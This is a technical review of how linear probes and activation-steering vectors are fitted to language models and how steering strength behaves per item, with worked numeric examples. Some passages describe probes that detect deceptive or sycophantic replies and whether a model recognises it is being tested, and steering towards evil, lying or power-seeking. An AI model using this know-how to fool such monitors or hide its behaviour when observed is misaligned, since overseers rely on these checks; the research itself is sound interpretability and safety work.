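# Fitted probes and per-item strength in activation steering of language models

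## How probes and steering vectors are fitted

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to the model's internal state while it runs. The weights and prompt stay unchanged, and the original behaviour returns once the addition stops. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as a way of adapting a trained model, alongside fine-tuning, which alters the weights, and prompting, which alters the input.

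A probe is a small classifier that takes the same internal state as input without changing it. It returns a number, such as a score for how deceptive a reply is. Someone has to fit both the probe and the steering vector to labelled examples from one particular model, and then choose how strongly to apply the vector. This strength can be fixed for all inputs or set per item, with a separate value for each input.

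### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and a related 70-billion-parameter model has 80. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Within a layer, an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network further processes each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream because layers add to the vector and never replace it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

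The hidden state, written h, is the value of that running sum for one token after a given layer. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries. The model has 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 hidden states, and anyone fitting a probe must choose among them.

A property like falsehood or flattery can show up along a single direction in this space partly because of how the layers compute. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and each row of the matrix gives a dot product with the input, which measures how far the input extends along one direction. Later layers can therefore easily use information that lies along a direction. The linear representation hypothesis makes the general claim that many high-level concepts correspond to directions in the model's internal space. Ostermann and colleagues need approximate linear structure only to be common and stable enough to act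 on, even if the hypothesis does not hold everywhere.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, point to features that no single direction captures, and to an experiment that found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code. Li and colleagues fitted a probe for truthfulness and then a second one perpendicular to it, which still performed better than chance, so "the truth direction" is best taken to mean one useful direction among several.

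### Fitting a linear probe

Fitting a probe or steering vector starts with texts that differ in the target property and, ideally, in nothing else. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, carried out the whole procedure on one model. For their deception data, they wrote each of 306 true facts as an assistant's reply and cut off the last five words, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. Each reply appeared twice, once under a system prompt describing an honest assistant and once under a prompt describing a deceptive one. Because the system prompt reveals the label, they kept only the tokens of the reply. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), they made 29% of the negative examples sincere agreements with a user who was right, to stop a probe from scoring well by detecting agreement alone.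 They did not measure whether the fitted probes separate the two kinds of agreement, so their sycophancy scores may still partly reflect agreement in general.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests how many examples are needed to fit a probe. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. The paper fitted spam probes on 1 to 10 positives, with either an equal number of negatives or 1,750 of them. Using the larger number of negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for the five best probes, and by 0.055 in a similar test on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. Adding positives written by another language model also helped. Doubling the set this way improved the probes about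 as much as doubling the real examples, but expanding it tenfold or twentyfold made them worse. Spam is an easy concept for these models, and the result may not carry over to subtler ones.

The experimenter runs the model on the texts and saves the hidden states, then chooses a layer, usually by fitting one probe per layer and keeping the layer that scores best on held-out examples. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes conversations, meaning those where a mistake could do real damage. To detect whether a prompt looks like a test, Nguyen and colleagues fitted 480 probes, one for each of 80 layers on each of six datasets, and the best ones clustered around layers 23 and 24. They picked layers using the same question set that produced their main AUROC of 0.816, which inflates that figure somewhat. But a random direction scored 0.517 on that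 set and prompt length alone scored 0.584, and picking the best of 80 layers is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

The choices interact, so the order of tuning matters. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes one sensible sequence. It starts with a provisional classifier and averages over tokens, shortlists five layers, then chooses the type of classifier and the token positions, and tunes the penalty last. For other models, it keeps the classifier and the averaging but chooses the layer again. The best token position for recording activations can also depend on the model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), it was the end-of-turn token for Gemma-3-27B and the last token of the prompt for Qwen-3.5-122B, though nearby positions did almost as well.

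A text has many tokens and the user of a probe wants one score, so something has to pool them. Tyagi and Heimersheim compare the standard options:

- take the hidden state of the last token only;
- average over all tokens;
- take the maximum;
- take a weighted average, with weights from a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to one);
- learn the weights along with the probe, which is known as an attention probe.

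The best option depends on where the evidence sits. In the sycophancy data of Bajwa and Poesio the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final answer. A last-token probe reached 0.879 on unfamiliar arithmetic questions, against 0.802 for averaging. For high-stakes conversations, where any turn may carry the clue, averaging won by 0.737 to 0.687. (Very long inputs need designs of their own.)

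Pooling should be the same in fitting and use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions on last tokens, then scored every token and kept the maximum score. AUROC fell in all six cases, by as much as 0.10 on truthfulness. The paper did not refit a direction for use at every token, so the loss is evidence against the mismatch but little evidence about maximum pooling itself.

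The classifier is usually logistic regression. It computes a probability p = σ(w·h + b), where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe score is w·h. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over N examples with labels y of 0 or 1. This is the loss in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), with λ for the size of the penalty. The penalty is not a refinement one can skip. With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, a great many choices of w separate the training set perfectly, and the penalty favours small weights among them. Experimenters tune λ on a development set, or borrow it: Bajwa and Poesio took theirs from an earlier deception study. They also rescaled every coordinate of h to zero mean and unit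 variance before fitting, and those means and variances then have to travel with the probe.

Another option is to use the mean difference as w, which is the average hidden state of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. This takes less compute because it requires no optimisation, and it has no settings to tune. Logistic regression often detects better, but the best direction for detection may not be the best for steering, as Bajwa and Poesio found for deception and high-stakes conversations.

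The last step is to choose the threshold t, the score at which a system acts. AUROC can't be used to choose it because it depends only on the order of the scores. Choosing t requires a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used for fitting. Nguyen and colleagues chose the t that maximises Youden's J, the share of positives the probe catches minus the share of negatives it wrongly flags, and used the same value for every other dataset. Bajwa and Poesio did not set a threshold, arguing that no value is comparable between types of probe or between familiar and unfamiliar data. Their results with a high-stakes probe support that caution. One version had a respectable AUROC of 0.774 on real conversations, but when t was set to flag only 1% of the harmless conversations, it caught about 5% of the serious ones. It caught 86% at the same false-alarm rate on test examples that resembled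 the training data.

### Fitting a steering vector

The recipe for a steering vector, written v, begins in much the same way. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which displays the behaviour. They gave the model each question twice, ending once with the letter of each answer, and recorded the hidden state at that letter. The vector is the mean difference over all n pairs:

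v = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Subtracting the activations within a pair cancels whatever the two examples share, including the topic, phrasing and format. The answer letter does not cancel, so Nguyen and colleagues split the answers evenly between A and B. Without this balance, part of the vector would represent the letter.

Any difference between the sets of examples, including an unintended one such as topic, can end up in the fitted vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, demonstrated this by drawing about 90% of their examples from a single cluster of topics. They compared each concept's average with the average over all concepts, a method similar to the mean difference. The resulting vector pointed mostly towards the topic (a cosine of 0.849, where 1 means the same direction), and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306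 on a scale from 0 to 2. The score stayed at 0.543 when they instead kept only the directions along which the target concept varies more than the others do.

Steering then replaces h with h + a v, where a is the strength, at a layer the researcher chooses. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer at strengths of −1 and 1 and kept the one with the largest effect, which was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. The best depth can differ for other targets. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered towards concepts such as Paris, measured the change in the probability of related words, and found that the best layer was about 80% of the way up in every Qwen3 model they searched. The best layer for a probe can also differ from the best layer for steering. For high-stakes conversations,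 Bajwa and Poesio found that detection worked best at layer 20 and steering worked best in a block from layer 6 to layer 10.

Researchers separately choose the token positions at which to estimate the vector and those at which to add it. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate the vector only at the last token of the prompt but add it at every token position.

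Li and colleagues say they have no theoretical argument for the best steering strength. They chose it with a sweep, trying a range of strengths on a small tuning split and keeping the best. They used only 81 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, for both fitting the directions and tuning. Their score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, since a model that always replies "I have no comment" would be truthful but useless. As strength increased, this product rose and then fell, because too little strength changes nothing (under-steering) and too much makes the output worse (over-steering). At the setting they chose, the product for LLaMA-7B rose from 30.5% to 43.5%.

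A sweep that tracks only the target behaviour does not detect the side effects of steering. Li and colleagues measured these as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, on ordinary web text. For two distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all possible next tokens x. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. The setting above produced a KL divergence of 0.40. Vicuna, a chat model they steered in the same way, had a larger gain in truthfulness (from 55.6% to 88.6%) but also a larger divergence, 1.41.

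Papers differ in how carefully they pick a strength from the sweep. Lim and colleagues use a separate calibration set, discard any setting that makes more than 10% of outputs invalid, and take the smallest strength that achieves 95% of the largest remaining effect. This strength is near the start of the plateau. Xenos and colleagues cross-validate the other settings of their method but not the strength, which they pick by its top score. They choose the strength this way for every method they compare, so it probably distorts the absolute scores more than the ranking.

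### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of thousands, with positive examples at (3, 1) and (5, 3) and negative examples at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The positive average is (4, 2) and the negative average is (1, 0), so the mean difference is v = (3, 2).

Used as a probe, the same vector gives scores of 11 and 21 to the positives and 5 and 1 to the negatives. Every positive outscores every negative, so the AUROC is 1. The two class averages score 16 and 3, so a threshold halfway between them is t = 9.5.

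Now take a new hidden state at (2, −1) and steer it at two strengths.

| Strength a | Hidden state after steering | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1) | 4 |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 0) | 10.5 |
| 2 | (8, 3) | 30 |

At a strength of 0.5, the point crosses the threshold and lands among the positive examples. At 2, it moves past all of them into a region with no training examples. The probe score rises linearly throughout, by 13 per unit of strength, so it can't be used to detect when the point has left the training data. In a real model, text starts to break down in this region.

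Logistic regression on these four points, with a very small penalty, would give weights that point along (1, 0), because the first coordinate alone separates the classes with the widest possible margin. This probe would ignore the second coordinate, which the steering vector still shifts.

### Why raw strengths do not transfer

The vector (3, 2) has a length, or norm, of about 3.6, so adding it at a strength of 0.5 shifts a hidden state by about 1.8. If the hidden state is (2, −1), with a norm of about 2.2, the shift is about 80% of that norm. At another layer the hidden state might be (20, −10), where the same shift is only 8% of the norm and may have no effect.

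*Angular Steering* (2025) found that hidden-state norms grew exponentially with depth in all the models tested, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state. The growth rate differed even within a model family. Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that one unit of raw strength moved the hidden state by 12% to 27% of its norm, with no clear relation to model size. Larger models had looked steadily easier to steer with raw units, one fixed layer and a simple readout. Correcting any one of these three choices removed the trend, although the confidence interval still allows a moderate increase with size.

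The usual remedy is a norm-relative strength. Steering then changes the hidden state h to h + c‖h‖v̂, where v̂ is the steering vector v scaled to length 1. With c = 0.2, the added vector is one fifth as long as the hidden state, at any layer of any model.

| Scale | Length of the push | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | a times the length of v | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Spread | a times the standard deviation of the data along v | Li and colleagues |
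| Class gap | a times the push that takes the average negative to the average positive | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Norm of each token | c times that token's own norm | Xenos and colleagues |
| Typical norm of the layer | c times the median norm on calibration prompts | Lim and colleagues |

Scaling by the norm makes strengths comparable, but the strengths selected still vary across models and concepts. Lim and colleagues ran the same sweep on three models to find the strength that makes each one decline to answer. They chose fractions of 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.65 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.05 for Gemma-3-12B, a thirteenfold difference even after normalising. For plain mean-difference vectors in a single Llama model, Xenos and colleagues selected strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 across 50 concepts, although some of the lowest values probably belong to concepts on which no strength worked.

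Scaling the push by the layer's norm can make it too strong close to the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used this scaling in a 2-billion-parameter model whose norm was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. The same grid of coefficients therefore pushed about two and a half times as hard at layer 24, and the text lost coherence. A norm-relative scale gives a sweep a reasonable starting range, but each model, layer and concept still needs its own sweep.

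### History

Steering is older than today's language models. Researchers working on image generators had long known that adding a suitable vector to an image's internal code could make a face smile. Four methods for language models date from 2023. Inference-time intervention, from Li and colleagues, fits a probe to each attention head and shifts the output of the heads whose probes perform best. Activation addition, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needs as few as two prompts and adds the difference between their activations at some of the token positions. Representation engineering, by Andy Zou and colleagues, gathered several techniques for extracting directions for concepts such as honesty and emotion. In December, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one to average out the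 noise.

### Everything fitted or chosen along the way

Fitting a probe and a vector involves settling all of the items below for one model and one collection of texts. These items do not update automatically when the model or the texts change, so each can become outdated.

- The labelled examples, and the rule for which of their tokens count.
- The layer for the probe, and the layer or block of layers for the vector.
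- The token position or pooling method, which has to be the same in fitting and in use.
- The probe's weights w and constant b, the penalty λ behind them, and any means and variances for rescaling h.
- The threshold t, along with the calibration set it came from.
- The steering vector v, including whatever topic or style crept in with the examples.
- The token positions that receive the vector.
- The strength, and the norm, spread or class gap that gives it a scale.
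- The scoring method and the quality limit that decided which strength won the sweep.

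## What theory says about steering strength

Li and colleagues had no theory of how strongly to steer. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse the question in a model simple enough to solve exactly, then compare the results with eleven real language models. They prove that the probability of most tokens peaks at a single steering strength, which depends on the context.

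### The simplified model

In the simplified model, every token in the vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept. An example in the paper has nine tokens in three concepts: the lowercase letters a, b and c, their capitals, and three Greek letters. A context, meaning the text so far, contains tokens from a single concept, such as "aab", but the next token may come from any concept. In the training data, each token has either a higher probability, p_in, after contexts of its own concept or a lower one, p_out, after all others. For instance, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

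The simplified model, known as an unconstrained features model, has no layers, and training can set the hidden state h for each context to any value. A matrix W then turns h into one number per token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities match those in the data. In a small trial, ordinary training reached a loss of 1.3318, very close to the theoretical minimum of about 1.3317.

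The steering vector v is the mean difference between the hidden states of q contexts from the target concept and q contexts from outside it.

### Why most tokens have a peak

Because W is linear, changing h to h + a v adds a times Wv to the logits. Perfect training makes each logit equal to ln p(z | c), the log-probability of token z after context c, plus a constant that is the same for all tokens and that the softmax ignores. Up to such a constant, then, the entry of Wv for token z is

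M(z) = (1/q) [Σ ln p(z | c) over positive contexts − Σ ln p(z | c) over negative contexts]

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the token's log-odds. It measures how much more likely the token is after positive contexts than after negative ones. For a token of the target concept, M(z) is ln(p_in/p_out), which is above zero. For any other token, M(z) is −f ln(p_in/p_out), which is zero or below. Here f is the share of negative contexts that come from the token's own concept.

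Steering therefore turns the log-probability ln p(z) into ln p(z) + a M(z). Taking exponentials and dividing by the total gives the central formula:

p_a(z) = p(z) exp(a M(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(a M(z′))

The derivative with respect to a shows when a token gains:

dp_a(z)/da = p_a(z) [M(z) − M̄(a)]

Here M̄(a) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. As a increases, a token becomes more likely while its M(z) exceeds this average and less likely once the average has passed it. The average rises with a unless all tokens have the same M, because its derivative is the variance of M. As a goes from very negative to very positive, the average climbs from the smallest M in the vocabulary to the largest, crossing every value in between exactly once. A token with an M between these extremes is most likely at the strength where the average equals its M(z). Tokens with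 the largest M keep becoming more likely as a increases, and those with the smallest M keep becoming less likely.

Tokens peak in the order of their M, so every token outside the target concept peaks before any token inside it. Raising the strength can therefore change which words steering brings out, as well as how often they appear.

### Two contexts that need different strengths

The context affects where a peak falls because it sets the starting probabilities, and therefore the starting average. As an invented example, suppose someone steers towards joy and only three tokens are possible: "ecstatic" (M = 2), "happy" (M = 1) and "tired" (M = −1). In a gloomy context, their starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80.

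"Happy" peaks when the average of M equals 1. Its own term then drops out of the sum, which leaves

0.05 e^(2a) × (2 − 1) = 0.80 e^(−a) × (1 + 1)

so e^(3a) = 32 and a = ln(32)/3, about 1.16. In a more cheerful context, with starting probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the same calculation gives e^(3a) = 8/3 and a peak at about 0.33.

| Strength a | Gloomy: ecstatic / happy / tired | Cheerful: ecstatic / happy / tired |
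|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.40 |
| 0.33 | 0.11 / 0.24 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.32 / 0.23 |
| 1.16 | 0.41 / 0.39 / 0.20 | 0.74 / 0.23 / 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.87 / 0.13 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.00 |

No single strength suits both contexts. At 0.33, the gloomy text still continues with "tired" about two times in three. At 1.16, the cheerful text continues with "ecstatic" three times in four, and "happy" is rarer than it was without steering. Just getting the two joyful words to outweigh "tired" takes a strength of about 0.60 in the gloomy context and none in the cheerful one.

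The formula holds for any starting probabilities if training is perfect. Under the stricter assumption that each token has only two probabilities, all contexts of one concept would share the same peaks, so the strength would need to vary only between concepts. An appendix to the paper relaxes this assumption by letting p_in vary between contexts.

### Whole concepts, prediction quality and very large strengths

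The probability of a concept, F, is the sum of its tokens' probabilities. Its log-odds, ln(F/(1 − F)), change with a at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. This rate is always positive for the target concept, so steering makes the concept steadily more likely, even while the probabilities of individual words within it rise and fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the result as a tanh curve in a rescaled strength. Any smooth probability curve can take that form if the rescaling is free, so the result is informative only in that the curve rises throughout and its log-odds have a bounded slope. In the joy example the slope stays between 2 and 3, so the curve is close to a standard S-shape.

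If a concept's tokens all have lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability falls steadily as steering strength increases. For other concepts, probability approaches zero at both extremes of steering strength if none of their tokens has the largest or smallest M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the probability of such concepts returns to its unsteered value, but their formula gives zero. An earlier theory by Park, Choe and Veitch predicted that the probabilities of concepts outside the target stay constant, but it assumed that different concepts have perpendicular directions and that v is the target's true direction.

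Steering also distorts the relative probabilities of words within a concept. In the gloomy context, "happy" starts out three times as likely as "ecstatic" and ends up much less likely. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) proposes dual steering as an alternative to plain addition and proves that it changes the target concept while disturbing the rest of the distribution as little as possible.

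Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real text. It is the average of −ln p(z) over the tokens that actually come next. With perfect training, the increase caused by steering equals the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions, which is how Li and colleagues measured side effects. For small strengths,

increase ≈ (a²/2) × the average over contexts of Var(M)

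where the variance uses the unsteered probabilities. There is no term in a alone, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum and a small step in either direction leads uphill. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. The variance is 0.85 in the gloomy context and 1.65 in the cheerful one, so a slight push costs about twice as much in the cheerful one. But the approximation is only local, and by a strength of 1.16 the exact increases are nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.83.

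At very large strengths, the simplified model puts all its probability on the tokens with the largest M. Real transformers behave differently because they normalise vectors (rescale them to a standard size) before each module and again before the output. Each later layer can therefore add only a bounded amount to the residual stream, so the steering term a v eventually outweighs everything else in it as a grows, and the last normalisation cancels the factor a. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if steering is applied at every token position, the logits approach those of the normalised steering vector alone, whatever the prompt. Cross-entropy then levels off, whereas in the simplified model it grows without limit.

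### Checks on eleven language models

The eleven models range from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and include versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. Gemma 3 12B generated 500 positive texts for each concept. The negative texts either expressed the opposite concept or came from the steered model when given an empty prompt.

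To look for peaks, they tracked the eight tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200. At middle and late layers, the probability of most of these tokens rose and then fell as strength increased, while a few kept rising. Many were related to the concept, such as "murderous" for evil and "laughter" for joy. Vectors fitted on 10 texts per side gave the same pattern. Choosing tokens by their probability at 200 leaves out any that peaked and vanished at lower strengths, so the test is better evidence for the shape of the curves than for the claim that most tokens have a peak.

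When the researchers steered the last layer, the tokens that came to dominate were the ones with the largest M(z), but this was generally not true when they steered middle layers. M(z) therefore helps explain why the curves bend, but anyone calculating strengths from the theory can't rely on it to identify the dominant tokens at the layers where people usually steer.

For whole concepts, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. Any related word counted, even in a sentence that made no sense. They describe the predicted S-shaped curve as "more often true than false". Early layers gave erratic curves, and the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again. The researchers attribute this to the judge counting words like "cold" and "sad"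 as evil at low strengths, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of the early rise. Their explanation is plausible, but they found it after seeing the dip. In other cases, punctuation displaced the concept's words.

The experiments best supported the predictions about cross-entropy. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose in all the models as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, fell as the researchers steered the models towards evil.

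### Other evidence that the context matters

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reach a similar formula from a different starting point. They treat steering as a change in the model's prior probability for a concept, and examples in the prompt as evidence for it. With N examples, the log-odds of the behaviour are

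b + k a + g N^r

where b, k, g and r are fitted numbers and r is below 1. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. Predictions for strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the strength at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not, a = −(b + g N^r)/k. Each further example lowers this strength. The formula is closer to a usable rule than anything in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' work, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many questions, so it gives the same strength for every prompt with, say, 16 examples. They also restricted the main analysis to strengths at which the behaviour still rose steadily, up to 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others, which makes a good fit easier.

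*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compares steering towards a long time horizon under two prompt conditions. The median strength needed to reach a probability of one half was 0.33 in one condition and 0.47 in the other. Gemma 2 2B had no such strength in one condition because its probability started at 0.93. Logistic curves fitted the responses almost perfectly, with a median R² of 0.99999 over 468 fits. However, the measured response was the output of a probe at the last layer, and a logistic probe should produce a logistic curve if the hidden state moves in a roughly straight line. The shift between conditions is therefore a more useful finding than the close fit.

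### Where the assumptions break down

In the simplified model, one unit of strength adds the same amount, M(z), to the logit of token z in every context. In a real model, the layers after the steered one transform the added vector in a way that depends on the input. For small strengths, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) approximates the change in the logits as a J(x)v, where a is the strength, v is the steering vector, and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state for input x. M(z) then varies between prompts, so the strength that real inputs need could vary more than the simplified model implies.

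*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) goes further and gives each sample its own axis. It models a steering vector's effect as the product of two terms, one for the vector's component along that axis and one for its perpendicular component. Under this formula, a vector perfectly aligned with the axis would have no effect, which is the opposite of what the simplified model implies. However, the product form is an assumption.

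The simplified model applies W directly to the steered state. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested when this is accurate by applying the output matrix of real models to their intermediate layers. The weight that the steering vector gave to the target word through this matrix correlated with the actual effect of steering at 0.73 to 0.84 across three models. But in Gemma 2 2B, steering at a middle layer had no effect on factual tasks such as naming a country from its capital. A nonlinear probe could recover the answers at that layer, but the output matrix could not. Steering worked only at late layers, where the output matrix could recover them too. If the vector does not connect to the output at a given layer, no steering strength makes up for it. For refusal, however, a mean-difference vector did work at the middle layer of a small Llama model.

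In the simplified model, the target concept's log-odds keep growing with the steering strength a and never flatten. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the log-odds in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B rise in a straight line, then bend, then plateau. They explain this by supposing that hidden states normally lie near a curved surface, and that the later layers decode a state less reliably the further steering moves it from that surface. Their equation fits with R² above 0.95 in most settings, but it has up to nine adjustable parameters per curve, so the good fit is weak evidence for the surface. Normalisation would also produce a plateau.

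The proofs cover only mean-difference vectors, but the broad pattern seems to extend further. Xu and colleagues saw the same stages with trained vectors and with changes to the weights. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features, and also finds a roughly single-peaked response to strength.

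Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". This follows only if the model already predicts its training data perfectly and is scored on that same data. A model can still improve on particular tasks. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that a broad range of moderate strengths made Llama 3.2 1B more accurate on commonsense and arithmetic questions, before accuracy began to fall at a strength of 0.5. The effect of steering also depends on which text is scored. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cross-entropy of steered replies under the unsteered model, prompted for good behaviour. For most of the methods tested, cross-entropy was lowest near the best steering strength, though for one method it rose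 when the target was honesty.

The theory assumes that each context contains one concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, since real prompts mix concepts and abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. "Joy" has a recognisable vocabulary, but a lie can use exactly the same words as a true statement, which may be why lying gave some of the messier curves.

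### From the theorems to a choice of strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a strength in two steps:

1. Find the largest strength a* before the output clearly degenerates, for example because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the prompt stops mattering. Search only between 0 and a*.
2. Within that range, pick the strength that makes the concept most frequent while keeping the loss of quality, such as the rise in cross-entropy, under a set limit.

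This narrows the search but does not replace it. It resembles the calibration that Lim and colleagues did without the theory, except that they chose the smallest strength that achieved most of the effect. If the target concept keeps becoming more likely as strength increases, as in the theorem, the second step always selects the largest strength allowed by the quality limit, which the theorems do not help to set.

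The procedure also yields one strength for all inputs if the user measures quality as an average over a body of text. In the simplified model, one could instead limit the rise in cross-entropy to B for each context and solve the small-strength formula for a = √(2B/Var(M)). With B = 0.1, the strength would be about 0.49 for the gloomy context and 0.35 for the cheerful one. A strength of 0.49 is still too weak to make joy the more likely outcome in the gloomy context, and the cheerful context needed no steering. The calculation also requires M(z), which predicted the winning words poorly at middle layers.

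Taimeskhanov and colleagues take the moving peaks as a reason to adapt the strength to the prompt, and cite two methods that do so, MERA and DSAS. They leave a principled rule for computing the strength to future work. Garreau (2026) lists an "actionable choice of α" (the strength) among the open problems in *Towards understanding steering strength*, a talk on the same results.

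## How unevenly one fixed strength works across items and behaviours

If the strength an input needs depends on its context, a single fixed strength should suit some inputs and fail others. Researchers measure the size of this problem by steering hundreds of inputs with the same vector and recording how much the model's output changes for each one. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reported the first such per-example measurements. Earlier work, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, had mostly reported averages.

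### Steerability of single examples

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as seeking power or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. They fitted a mean-difference vector for each dataset and tested it on held-out questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question they computed

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that displays the behaviour and y⁻ is the other answer. They measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Its slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength raises m by 2, and a negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour. Tan and colleagues call such examples anti-steerable.

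A negative slope does not always change the answer. If m falls from 5 to 4, the model still picks y⁺. The slope also summarises the response poorly when it is far from linear. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) rejected straight lines for its data and warns that slopes shrink as the response nears a ceiling. Tan and colleagues refitted their slopes over other ranges of strength and found similar trends.

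Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several, almost half the questions were anti-steerable. The slopes formed one cluster in some datasets and two in others, such as the one on short-sighted rewards. In some cases, one of the two clusters was below zero.

A figure near 50% is a poor result, because a vector that only made the model favour "A" would also produce it. The behaviour's answer is labelled A in half the questions and B in the other half, so such a vector would help half of them and harm the rest. Tan and colleagues found that in some datasets the vector worked better when the behaviour's answer was A, and in others when it was B, with a similar split between "Yes" and "No". This bias appeared even though they had balanced the labels in the fitting data. It explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

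Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets (1 would mean identical rankings). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. When they repeated the layer search for the worst datasets, almost all had the same best layer as before, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the failures.

### What happens when the prompt changes

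In the same survey, Tan and colleagues tested four shifts between the prompt used for fitting and the one used for steering. In two, they fitted the vector under an ordinary system prompt, then tested it with a user message that began with a sentence encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." In the other two, they fitted the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and tested it with a user message that discouraged the behaviour, or the reverse.

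Steerability fell on average, more so in Qwen, but behaviours that were easy to steer before the shift mostly remained so. The rank correlation between steerability before and after was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it does not normally do, although the correlations between the gap in behaviour and the quality of transfer were weak (−0.26 and −0.46).

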